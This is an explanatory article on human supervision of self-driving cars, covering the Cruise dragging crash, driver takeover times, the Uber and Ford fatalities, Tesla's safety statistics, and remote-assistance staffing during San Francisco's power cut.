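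The woman was crossing against the signal. While she was in the robotaxi's lane, the car accelerated from 5.5 to 13.5 miles an hour because the AI predicted she would be out of the way before it arrived. She stopped in the next lane, where oncoming traffic blocked her path, and a car with a human driver hit her. The impact threw her back into the robotaxi's lane, about 21 feet ahead of it. Braking at that moment would have prevented the robotaxi from hitting her, but the software didn't command it until half a second later. The robotaxi hit her at nearly 19 miles an hour, ran over her and stopped.

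The car stayed still for about a twentieth of a second. The software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, so the car began to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, reaching 7.7 miles an hour. Remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. It stopped nearly nine seconds after the impact.

The investigation found no hardware or software failure, so this kind of problem falls under ISO 21448. A duplicate computer running the same software would probably have made the same decision. Koopman notes that the AI had also lost track of the woman before the impact, although she had been in clear view for most of the previous 38 seconds.

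Two simpler functions did limit the harm. The software braked for an object in the road ahead, even though it no longer reliably recognised the object as a pedestrian. Later, her body resisted the car's motion and caused one wheel to spin. The software detected the wheel slip and stopped the car, which might otherwise have dragged her for up to 100 feet. Both functions reacted late, but they show how a simple check can catch a problem that more complex perception has missed.

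The fallback, which the Simplex pattern relies on as the safe option, was the weak point. Pulling over is safe only if the car can detect what is around and underneath it, which is unusually hard right after a collision. The woman was too close to the car for its lidar to detect her properly, and although a side camera showed her legs, the software did not identify them as a person's. Koopman argues that a car should not move after such a crash until it has established where every vulnerable person is, including under the vehicle.

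Cruise changed the software and, according to NHTSA, recalled 950 vehicles that could try to pull over after a collision when they should have stayed still. Cruise reported that California had already suspended its driverless permits on October 24, partly because, according to the regulator, the company had failed to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash.

Staying still can also cause problems. Cruise had faced criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic, and robotaxis in Wuhan have since stopped in live traffic. A single rule for every safe stop is therefore a poor choice. A car with a failing sensor on a highway may need to reach the shoulder, while a car that has just hit someone should stay where it is unless moving is clearly safer.

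Koopman recommends that the car wait briefly for remote assistance after a collision. His second paper on the crash, *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), concludes that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging entirely. Blocking the lane for a few more seconds would have done little harm by comparison. But this design relies on human backup, because although the car can brake on its own, it needs a person to decide when it is safe to move again.

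## A person in the driver's seat as supervisor

In supervised driving, a person sits in the driver's seat as the AI's backup, with a brake pedal and a direct view of the road. This works only if the person is watching when the AI fails and can act before the car hits something.

### A takeover, second by second

Suppose the driving AI has missed the stalled truck while the driver is glancing at the navigation screen. The driver has to notice that something is wrong, look up, and understand that the dark shape is a truck and that it isn't moving. The driver then has to decide whether to brake or steer round it, which may mean checking the next lane, before moving a foot to the pedal.

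*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 experiments that timed this sequence, from the takeover request or the first sign of danger to the driver's first action. The average time was 2.72 seconds across all conditions, 2.14 seconds for supervised systems, and 2.80 seconds for Level 3 and above. The truck becomes visible at 300 feet, and the car covers 171 feet in 2.14 seconds. That leaves 129 feet, but the car needs about 220 to stop on the wet road, so an average driver would hit the truck at about 35 miles an hour.

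The time depends heavily on what the driver was doing and how the car gave its warning:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a phone or other device | 1.33 seconds longer |
| Eyes closed beforehand | 1.19 seconds longer |
| Warning by light only, instead of by sound | 1.41 seconds longer |
| No takeover request | 0.58 seconds longer |
| Second takeover in the experiment | 1.00 second shorter |

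The last row suggests that real drivers, who may go months between takeovers, are slower than the averages indicate. Almost all the experiments also took place in simulators, and only five used a real car. Two of the researchers, Martens and Zhang, add in *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that the figures are means, so individual drivers can take much longer, and that collisions come from these outliers. Conditions that slowed the average driver also tended to make takeover times vary more.

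A quick takeover isn't necessarily a good one, because a driver who brakes after one second may not yet know what is in the next lane. Drivers take longer to respond when they have more time. In an earlier review that Zhang and colleagues cite, drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds to respond, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. One group with a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds. Liang (2025) likewise reports that takeovers are generally slower but better when drivers have more time.

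### Why watching is harder than driving

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), writing mainly about industrial plants, with some examples from aircraft. Designers automate a task because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to handle whatever the designers could not automate. The operator has to step in when something unusual is happening, which takes more skill than normal, but skills fade without use.

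Operators also need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge notes that people who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. A supervising driver who has stopped paying attention has about two seconds to do the same.

Third, she cites experiments by Norman Mackworth to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot watch effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Mackworth's volunteers watched a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and reported when it moved two steps instead of one. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half hour and 26% in the second, and the miss rate rose only slightly after that.

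The volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the jumps, which is better than Bainbridge's "impossible" suggests. But a jump came every few minutes, while a good driving AI may go months without a serious error, and people miss more when what they are looking for is rare. In Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when one image in a hundred did.

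Drivers also seem to pay less attention as they gain experience with a supervised system. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed volunteers who used Volvo's system for a month. By the end, the volunteers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement, such as taking both hands off the wheel or using a phone.

Some of Bainbridge's remedies are hard to apply to a car. She suggests regular periods of manual control, practice in simulators, and automatic systems that fail obviously. An AI that has not detected a truck gives no obvious sign of it, because the car drives as smoothly as it would on an empty road. For failures that develop within seconds, she recommends a reliable automatic response instead of a human one. She concludes that if engineers cannot provide that automatic response and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they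 should not build the process.

### A better AI with a worse supervisor

An invented example shows how a better AI could make the whole system less safe. Suppose an AI fails once every 1,000 miles, and its supervisors catch 99.9% of the failures. They miss one in 1,000, so there is one unrecovered failure per million miles. A better AI fails only once every 100,000 miles, but its supervisors catch just 80% of the failures. They miss one in five, so there is one unrecovered failure per 500,000 miles, twice the earlier rate.

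A system that fails less often is less safe under supervision only if the share of failures that drivers miss rises by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. Here the failure rate falls by a factor of 100 and the missed share rises by a factor of 200. If drivers caught 90% of the more reliable system's failures, the two systems would be equally safe.

If drivers miss more failures after the AI improves, they have become worse at catching the same failures, through inattention or lost skill, or the new AI has introduced failures of its own. The greater difficulty of the remaining failures cannot be the whole explanation. If the better AI had only eliminated easy failures, drivers would already have been missing the hard ones, and crashing as a result, before the improvement.

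Both are plausible. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to rescue the first AI every month and the second about once in eight years. But a 200-fold rise in the miss rate is far larger than anything in the attention experiments, and it depends on the first supervisors being almost perfect. If they had caught 99% of failures instead, the first system would have had one unrecovered failure per 100,000 miles, and the hundredfold improvement in the AI would have made the car only five times safer.

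The effect also has a limit, because once an AI needs a person to intervene less than once in a million miles, the car is safer than the first system even if the supervisor is asleep. The danger arises before that point, when the AI drives well enough that people stop watching but still needs their supervision.

### A paid supervisor in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road at night. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in 2019 that the driving AI detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. But the AI kept changing how it classified her, and each time it discarded its record of her earlier movements, so it failed to predict her path.

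Uber had trained the operator and was paying her to watch the road. She was looking down at a phone that was streaming a television show, and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to react. It named her distraction as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for poor oversight and for doing too little about operators' complacency.

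Uber had also weakened the backup by reducing the crew from two people to one and by disabling the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's AI was driving. In Volvo's later simulations, the emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations. A simple independent check might therefore have prevented the collision even though the human supervisor did not.

### Autopilot and the insurance data

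Most supervisors are customers without special training. NHTSA began investigating Autopilot, Tesla's older driver-assistance system, in 2021, after Teslas using it hit stationary emergency vehicles. The agency identified 211 crashes in which the front of a Tesla hit a vehicle or obstacle even though an attentive driver would have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In 59 of the 109 crashes it could examine in detail, the hazard was visible for at least five seconds before the crash, more than twice the average takeover time for supervised driving.

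In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them a software update with stronger warnings to pay attention. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024 but immediately opened another into whether the recall had worked, because updated cars were still crashing. The first investigation found only failures of supervision and could not count the times drivers stepped in, so it does not give a catch rate.

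Insurance records allow a fairer comparison, since they include cars that did not crash. The Highway Loss Data Institute (HLDI), the sister organisation of IIHS, compared Nissans and BMWs with and without supervised driving systems. In 2024 it reported that emergency braking and similar features were associated with fewer claims, but it found no convincing evidence that supervised driving prevented additional claims. The records show which cars had the system but not when drivers used it, and these systems did much less than Tesla's current one. The result is a good reason to doubt that a driving AI automatically makes a supervised car safer, but it doesn't rule out that some do.

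In 2024, IIHS also published its first ratings of the safeguards that supervised systems use to keep drivers engaged. It rated 11 of the 14 systems poor and only one acceptable.

### Two Fords and the vehicles they did not detect

Two fatal crashes in early 2024 closely resemble the stalled truck example. In both, a Ford Mustang Mach-E hit stationary vehicles at night with BlueCruise on. BlueCruise is Ford's supervised system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reports that neither the driver nor the car braked or steered before either crash.

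In San Antonio, a Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a highway. A car in front of the Ford swerved round the Honda, but the Ford hit it at 74.7 miles an hour, killing the Honda's driver. In the last five seconds before the crash, the Ford's driver looked mostly at the screen that would have shown his navigation directions, and at the road for at most 0.4 seconds in total. A camera was tracking his eyes, but the monitoring system classified him as attentive throughout and gave no warning.

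The system warned drivers only after they had looked away for more than five seconds, and a 0.2-second glance at the road reset the timer. A driver could look away for 4.8 seconds, glance up for 0.2 seconds and repeat this for the whole trip without a warning. That driver would watch the road 4% of the time and, at the Ford's speed, travel over 500 feet between glances.

The crash in Philadelphia killed two people. The driver, impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone, was traveling at about 72 mph in a 45-mph work zone. The monitoring system could not distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held between the driver's eyes and the road. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence, and the case was still pending in March 2026, according to Newsday.

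The cars' other safeguards had the same weakness. Ford designed its adaptive cruise control to ignore vehicles that its sensors have never detected moving when the car is traveling above 65 miles an hour, because it was worried that the car would mistake signs and bridges for stopped traffic and brake without cause. The owner's manual did not mention this. Emergency braking relied on the car's camera and radar agreeing with high confidence, and Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to reach that confidence in conditions like these. The automation was therefore most likely to need the driver's help with a stationary vehicle at night and at highway speed, but neither driver was watching.

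The NTSB attributed both crashes to the drivers' failure to respond, and found that they had relied too much on the automation. It recommended that Ford detect repeated short distractions, keep emergency braking on whenever BlueCruise is in use, and limit speeding. According to KTVZ, Ford answered that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". The two positions are compatible, because a system can work as its maker intended and still be poorly suited to how people use it.

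Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, from a post the driver wrote on an online forum. Its data programmes did not transmit direct signs of a crash, such as an airbag deploying. Manufacturers can miss even fatal crashes, so their counts of less serious ones deserve some scepticism.

### The verdict against Tesla

Courts have begun to divide responsibility between the supervisor and the manufacturer. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside it. Tesla argued that McGee alone was at fault because he was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's speed control.

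In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. It awarded $42.6 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, and Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the case as pending. It also summarises a brief in which business groups argue that the verdict would require carmakers to adopt features that are not standard. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least reduce the punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. The same article mentions a separate NHTSA inquiry into Tesla crashes in poor visibility.

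If the verdict stands, a carmaker will find it harder to argue in its defence that the driver had agreed to watch the road. The verdict does not measure how dangerous Autopilot is.

### Better supervisors

Trained test drivers can do much better than the operator in Tempe. In 2020, Waymo published the record of 6.1 million miles of driving with trained operators aboard, along with a small number of driverless miles. Its cars had 18 contacts with other road users. Waymo also simulated what would have happened if the operators had not taken over, and found another 29 contacts. On these figures, the operators prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or 62%. They probably prevented a larger share of the contacts that were preventable, since several of the 18 involved other drivers running into a Waymo car. The estimate is weakened by its reliance on Waymo's own simulations.

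These operators were supervised professionals. Google, where Waymo began, had a different experience when it let employees use an early highway system around 2013. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, later described videos of them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones while the cars travelled at up to 56 miles an hour. The company gave up on designs that hand control back to a person and concentrated on driverless cars.

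Carmakers rely on cameras to keep customers attentive, a job that managers do with professional drivers. A camera that adds up short glances away from the road, as the NTSB recommends, would probably have warned the driver in San Antonio. But a driver can look at a hazard without responding to it. Victor and colleagues (2018) had 76 people supervise a very reliable system on a test track, where the car eventually drove towards a stationary object. Twenty-one of them crashed into the object even though they were looking at it, and many had expected the car to deal with it. Better cameras can therefore help drivers who miss failures because they look away, but they do little about misplaced trust.

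### Tesla's figures for supervised driving

The strongest argument for supervised driving comes from Tesla's current system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. According to Electrek, Tesla's safety page lists one major collision per 5.3 million miles with FSD, compared with one per 660,000 miles for the average American driver. By those figures, the AI and its supervisor together would be eight times safer than the average driver.

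Much of the gap comes from the choice of comparison. Koopman, in *New Tesla FSD safety data*, objects that the average American car is more than 12 years old, so it lacks many of a Tesla's safety features. Teslas that people drive themselves with those features switched on had a major collision about every 2.2 million miles, according to figures in Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* (2026). Against that baseline, FSD is about 2.4 times safer rather than eight times.

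The headline comparison also counts crashes differently on each side. Tesla records collisions through its cars' electronics, whereas its national estimate uses a government sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. Tesla acknowledges that such differences could raise or lower the estimate. Electrek's *Tesla’s own AI trainers don’t trust ‘Full Self-Driving’ or its safety stats* reports that a Reuters investigation found the published advantage inflated by a factor of about three.

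Reuters also interviewed former Tesla workers who had labelled its driving footage, and seven said they wouldn't trust FSD to drive them (Carrier Management, 2026). Their distrust is understandable, but it is weak evidence of how often the system fails, because people who do this work may see far more failures than an ordinary owner would.

Tesla makes a more careful comparison in *Article 39*, its evidence for an exemption from European rules. The data cover nearly 2 billion miles driven with FSD in North America in 2025. Depending on the type of road, cars using FSD had 40% to 69% fewer major collisions per mile than manually driven Teslas with active safety features. Comparing similar cars on similar roads removes two of the largest objections to the headline figures.

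However, drivers choose when to use FSD, and Tesla could not adjust for weather, darkness, traffic or the difficulty of the situation. Tesla describes the results as associations, not proof that FSD caused the difference. Suppose, for example, that Teslas have one major collision per 4 million miles in dry weather and one per million in rain, whether a person or FSD is driving. If 30% of human-driven miles but only 5% of FSD miles are in the rain, FSD's collision rate will be about 40% lower even though FSD is no safer. An effect of this size could account for the smallest of Tesla's differences but not the largest. Even if nobody in the example used FSD in the rain, its collision rate would be only 47% lower.

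Tesla also reports that only 2.5% of 513 million lane changes with FSD came shortly after a driver-monitoring warning, and concludes that drivers were attentive. That conclusion depends on what triggers a warning, since the Ford driver in San Antonio would also count as attentive by this measure.

FSD with a supervisor is probably safer than an ordinary driver in a similar Tesla, though by less than Tesla advertises. Independent researchers would need the underlying data to measure the difference. The figures for the first European countries to allow the system cover less than four months, and zecar advises caution until someone outside Tesla has verified them.

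These figures all measure the AI and a human supervisor together. If drivers prevented ten collisions for every one that happened, FSD without them would have eleven times as many. Tesla publishes the number of collisions but not how many the drivers prevented, so its record cannot justify removing the supervisor. The same problem applies to figures from robotaxis with monitors aboard.

### Level 3: time to take over

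At Level 3 the person may read or work, so the car has to give them time to take over. Zhang and colleagues cite one earlier review which concluded that less than seven seconds is too short for a fully distracted driver, and another that considered ten seconds adequate. Under United Nations Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, the driver generally has ten seconds before the car begins to stop itself.

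The stalled truck leaves less than four seconds to respond, so a Level 3 AI has to handle such emergencies alone and stop safely if the person never responds. An AI that can do both is close to Level 4. The person is useful mainly for continuing the trip once the car reaches the limits of its operating conditions, such as the end of a mapped highway.

Level 3 avoids the worst problem of supervised driving, because nobody relies on the person to notice a failure the AI doesn't detect. But if such a failure happens, the person is even less likely to catch it, because they are allowed to look elsewhere. Level 3 is therefore safer than supervised driving only if the AI rarely misses anything serious.

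Carmakers have limited Level 3 systems to easy conditions. In 2021, Honda began leasing 100 cars in Japan with a system for traffic jams. Mercedes-Benz introduced its system in Germany in 2022 and later in California and Nevada, where it worked on certain highways at up to 40 miles an hour. Ford plans its first Level 3 system for 2028, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026). The fleets so far have been too small, and their driving too easy, to give a crash rate that can be compared with the human benchmark.

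### When the human drives and the AI intervenes

Bainbridge observed that automation gives people a task that only someone in active control can do. Having the human drive while the software monitors avoids this problem. Driving keeps the person's attention and skill in use, and the software can monitor without the lapses that boredom causes in people. The two also tend to fail for different reasons. For example, a phone can distract the driver but does not affect the car's radar.

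Automatic emergency braking is the best-measured example. The Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety, in which carmakers pool data with NHTSA, reported in 2025 that the braking cut the rate of crashes into the vehicle ahead by 46% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52% in those from 2021 to 2023. These results are more convincing than most of the evidence for supervised driving because they come from millions of cars with ordinary owners.

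The benefit is much smaller for pedestrians. The same study found only 9% fewer frontal crashes with them, and earlier IIHS research found no benefit on dark roads without street lights. Tesla's figures, like the studies of rear-end crashes, suggest a benefit. When people drove its cars, they had a major collision every 855,000 miles without active safety features and every 2.2 million miles with them. But the cars without these features are mostly early models, so part of the difference may come from their age and their owners.

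Speed also limits automatic braking. When the American Automobile Association tested 2024 models against a stationary target, the cars avoided every collision at up to 35 miles an hour and none at 55. Braking still makes an unavoidable crash less forceful, but a driver who misses the stalled truck cannot count on the software to stop in time. Making the brakes act earlier would help but would also cause more false alarms, which is why Ford ignored stationary vehicles at high speed.

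Newer systems may manage this trade-off better. A standard that NHTSA issued in 2024 requires emergency braking to prevent collisions with a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles an hour. The NTSB notes that the standard addresses the kind of crash that happened in San Antonio and Philadelphia. However, the tests take place on dry pavement, and a car needs considerably more room to stop in the rain.

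## Remote staff who help driverless cars

When nobody sits in the driver's seat, the people who back up the AI work in an office, sometimes thousands of miles away. They normally look at the road only after the car sends a request for help, so they cannot catch a hazard that the AI misses.

### From the car's question to the answer

In a letter to Senator Markey, Aurora (2026), which runs driverless trucks, compares its remote staff to the dispatchers who advise human truckers. A robotaxi that has stopped behind the stalled truck sends a question with video from its cameras and, at some companies, a proposed plan. Software assigns the question to a free agent with the right training. The agent answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path. The car compares the suggestion with what its sensors currently detect, then follows it, delays it or rejects it. In one video, a Waymo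 car delays following a suggested route because a cyclist is about to enter that route.

According to Waymo's letter to the senator, an agent takes seconds on average to answer a question, and the AI usually resolves it before the agent replies. The agent then returns to a pool and may help a different car next.

Motional, another robotaxi developer, reports that about 90% of its remote sessions in 2022 dealt with unusual stationary obstacles. Now only about 6% do, because the cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles. These figures are shares of all sessions, so they do not show whether the cars request help less often.

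### Why remote staff cannot prevent a crash

There is a delay in sending video to the agent and an answer back to the car. Waymo gives a typical one-way delay of 150 milliseconds for its American staff and 250 milliseconds for its staff abroad, so a typical round trip abroad takes half a second. At 15 metres per second, or about 34 miles an hour, a car travels 7.5 metres in that time.

If the agent also takes 2.14 seconds to react, the previous section's average for supervising drivers, the car travels another 32 metres, or nearly 40 in total. That total applies only if the agent is already watching the right car. In practice, the car first has to recognise the danger, send a request and wait for an agent to become free. The AI therefore has to do all the emergency braking itself.

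The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. No research or federal standard sets a similar limit for remote assistance. The senator's office criticises Waymo for the longer delay to its overseas staff, but an extra tenth of a second matters much less when a stopped car is waiting for advice than when someone is driving remotely. Delayed video can still mislead an agent, for example if a pedestrian steps out just after the image was taken, so the car has to check every suggestion against the current scene.

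### When remote staff drive the car

Tesla's letter describes remote driving as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position. The car has to be stationary before remote driving starts, its software checks the quality of the connection, and the remote driver cannot exceed 10 miles an hour. At that speed, the car moves about 2.2 metres in half a second.

Remote drivers still make mistakes at low speed, although the low speed limits the damage. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) describes three crashes. In July 2025, a remote driver drove a car over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 miles an hour. In January 2026, another hit a construction barricade at 9 miles an hour. Both crashes happened in Austin with a safety monitor behind the wheel, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*.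 In May 2026, a remote operator helping a car out of a dead-end street in Houston hit a hidden tree stump at 2 miles an hour, causing minor damage.

Companies file crash reports only after crashes, so Electrek's point that every remote intervention in Tesla's reports ended in a collision would be true however well the staff drove. Tesla does not publish how often its staff drive remotely, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Fences and barricades do not move, so delay alone probably does not explain the crashes. The remote drivers may also have had a poor view or misjudged the distance.

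Waymo says it has never used remote driving. It does have a tool for a car that has stopped in the lane beside the shoulder of a fast road. An agent can prompt the car to creep forward at 2 miles an hour with the steering at a fixed angle. As of February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training.

### When the advice is wrong

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings on the Waymo car, mentioned in the first section, that passed a school bus after a remote agent's mistake. On January 12, 2026, the car, which had no passengers, was approaching a bus that was picking up children on the other side of a street in Austin. The car stopped and sent remote staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but an agent in Novi, Michigan,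 answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and there were no crashes.

Senator Markey's office asked whether the agent had an American driver's licence and whether a slow connection had delayed the video. The agent was in Michigan, so Waymo's use of overseas staff does not explain this mistake. The AI stopped correctly, then drove on after the agent gave it the wrong answer.

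This case also shows why the car's ability to reject advice gives only limited protection. The car can use its sensors to check a suggested path for obstacles, but it is much harder for it to check an agent's answer about something its software could not determine with confidence. One remedy would be to have the car consult a second agent before passing anything that might be a school bus, which would take only a few seconds. Remote advice does not explain the whole problem, since Waymo had recalled 3,067 cars a month earlier for a software update after other incidents involving school buses.

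A crash report filed with NHTSA describes another Waymo car that began to move at a red light, then braked when it detected a moped. The rider also braked, fell on the wet road and slid to a stop in front of the car without touching it. Brad Templeton's blog, Brad Ideas, attributes a serious Waymo incident, apparently this one, to a remote operator's mistake.

### What the companies have disclosed

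Most public information about remote staff comes from Senator Markey's inquiry. At a Senate hearing on February 4, 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, revealed that some of the company's remote agents work in the Philippines, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The companies answered the inquiry in writing after the hearing.

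| Company | Staff on duty | Location | One-way delay | Direct control of the car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | About 70 | Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | None, apart from the 2 mph tool |
| Tesla | Not disclosed | Austin and Palo Alto | Not disclosed | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | Not disclosed | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst | None |
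| Baidu | No public figure found | No public figure found | No public figure found | Remote driving, according to Changing Lanes |

About half of Waymo's agents work in the Philippines, where they need a local driver's licence rather than an American one. The team that responds to collisions and deals with the police is entirely in the United States. Agents must pass a test for each type of request they handle and recertify every six months. In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited the programme and confirmed that it followed industry best practice.

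Tesla trains its staff in the classroom and behind the wheel, then tests them on simulated cases. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, says its training meets California's requirements and that staff get more training when its service area grows.

Working conditions also vary. Aurora's staff work 12-hour shifts. At May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, shifts last less than eight hours, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes of work. None of the companies has published error rates that would show whether these differences matter.

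### How demand can outrun the staff

A simple formula gives the average number of agents who are busy at any moment:

Busy agents = cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

If 1,000 cars each ask for help once every two hours, and each request takes 30 seconds, about 4 agents are busy at a time on average (1,000 × 1/2 × 1/120). If something unusual makes each car ask every five minutes, and each request takes a minute, 200 agents are busy (1,000 × 12 × 1/60).

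Staffing for the average is not enough, because several cars may request help at once. If the requests in the first case arrive independently, eight agents would be enough about 97% of the time. But a power cut or a flood makes many cars request help at the same time, so a margin based on independent requests gives little protection.

Now suppose the company has only 70 of the 200 agents it needs. They can answer 70 requests a minute, so each of the 1,000 cars gets an answer about every 14 minutes. In that time, a car drives for four minutes, gets help for one and waits for more than nine. At any moment, about 650 of the cars are waiting for an agent.

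Outsiders cannot do this calculation for a real fleet because the companies do not disclose how often their cars request help. Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its AI drives, since the AI resolves most of them by itself. That is reasonable, but nobody can judge whether 70 agents are enough for 3,000 cars without knowing how many requests the agents have to answer and how long each one takes.

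### The San Francisco power cut

On December 20, 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic signals went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request to a remote agent to confirm that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025).

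Waymo (2026) gives a timeline in a filing with California's utilities regulator. The first signals failed around noon, and the cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours. At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose far above their usual level and agents took longer to answer. Some cars waited at the intersections, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and began parking the cars or calling them back to its depots.

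Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer. Waymo cautions that some of these stops had other causes, such as ordinary traffic. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved 62 cars, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

Such a fleet could overwhelm its staff if its cars often needed help. If all 829 cars had been on the road at once and each had needed 30 seconds of help every five minutes, a rate invented for illustration, they would have kept about 83 agents busy. Waymo reported only about 70 agents on duty worldwide two months later, and they also had to help its cars in other cities.

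*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In the city's account, a stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold, including 53 minutes on one call.

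Waymo knows of two cases in which first responders moved its cars. The city documented at least four involving driverless cars and believes its staff were too busy to record them all. Most of the 42 reports came after Waymo suspended its service, with the busiest period from 6 to 8 p.m., because the suspension did not immediately clear the cars from the streets.

The hotline had also failed earlier, on June 8, 2025, when dispatchers called it five times without an effective response. Waymo acted only after the mayor sent a text message.

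Philip Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the stoppage looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Waymo's explanation largely supports him. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was smaller, and had not adapted them to the larger fleet. The cars could cross dark intersections, but the human backup helped cause the blockage because some cars waited for staff who had too many requests to answer.

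In a post for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith notes that some of the stopped robotaxis were also blocking others. Staff may then have to move the cars in a particular order, which is difficult if the system treats each car's request separately.

Waymo has since added an alert for its staff when requests about dark signals surge. The company can also mark an area as having a power cut, so that cars there ask for confirmation less often. In the invented example, if the cars asked at a tenth of the previous rate, they would need about 8 agents instead of 83. Hiring enough people to handle the surge would be much harder, especially for an event that may happen once a year.

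Fewer confirmations also mean that the AI makes more decisions alone. Whether that is safe depends on how often agents prevented mistakes at dark signals, which Waymo has not disclosed. Zoox describes another option, making fewer cars available when its remote staff are too busy. This works best if the company acts before requests queue up, since cars that are already stuck still need help.

At a city hearing in March 2026, a Waymo manager said the company had improved its staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people it had added. He also would not commit to connecting the cars' software to the city's warnings about areas to avoid. Since July, a California law has required operators to provide a phone line that connects first responders to a person within 30 seconds. After another traffic breakdown involving Waymo cars on July 4, the mayor asked the state for tighter rules,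 according to KQED.

A wider disaster could be worse, because extra remote staff cannot help a car that has lost its connection to them. The December power cut knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

### China's rule for a lost connection

China has drafted a mandatory standard that addresses this dependence. Its drafters completed the version for approval on June 16, 2026, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the technology site of the Chinese media company Phoenix. The draft requires the AI to work out and carry out a reasonable response using only the systems in the car if the connection is unstable or remote assistance fails.

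China's industry ministry had published an earlier draft for comment in February, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). On March 31, between the two drafts, Baidu's robotaxis lost contact with the company's servers and stopped on main roads in Wuhan. The cars responded without human help by stopping where they were, so the new rule would change little if regulators accepted a halt in a busy lane as reasonable. It would change much more if they required the car to drive to a safer place whenever its sensors and brakes still worked.

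American companies already say that their vehicles can do this. Aurora's trucks, for example, are supposed to pull off the freeway safely if a remote specialist does not respond. A mandatory standard would require companies to demonstrate it. Regulators would also need to decide when assistance has failed. In San Francisco, many cars could reach Waymo's system but had to wait for an agent, so a rule that covered only broken connections would not have addressed the main problem. A time limit would cover both broken connections and long waits. For instance, after 30 seconds without an answer, the car could proceed if it determined that this was safe, or otherwise look for a place to park.

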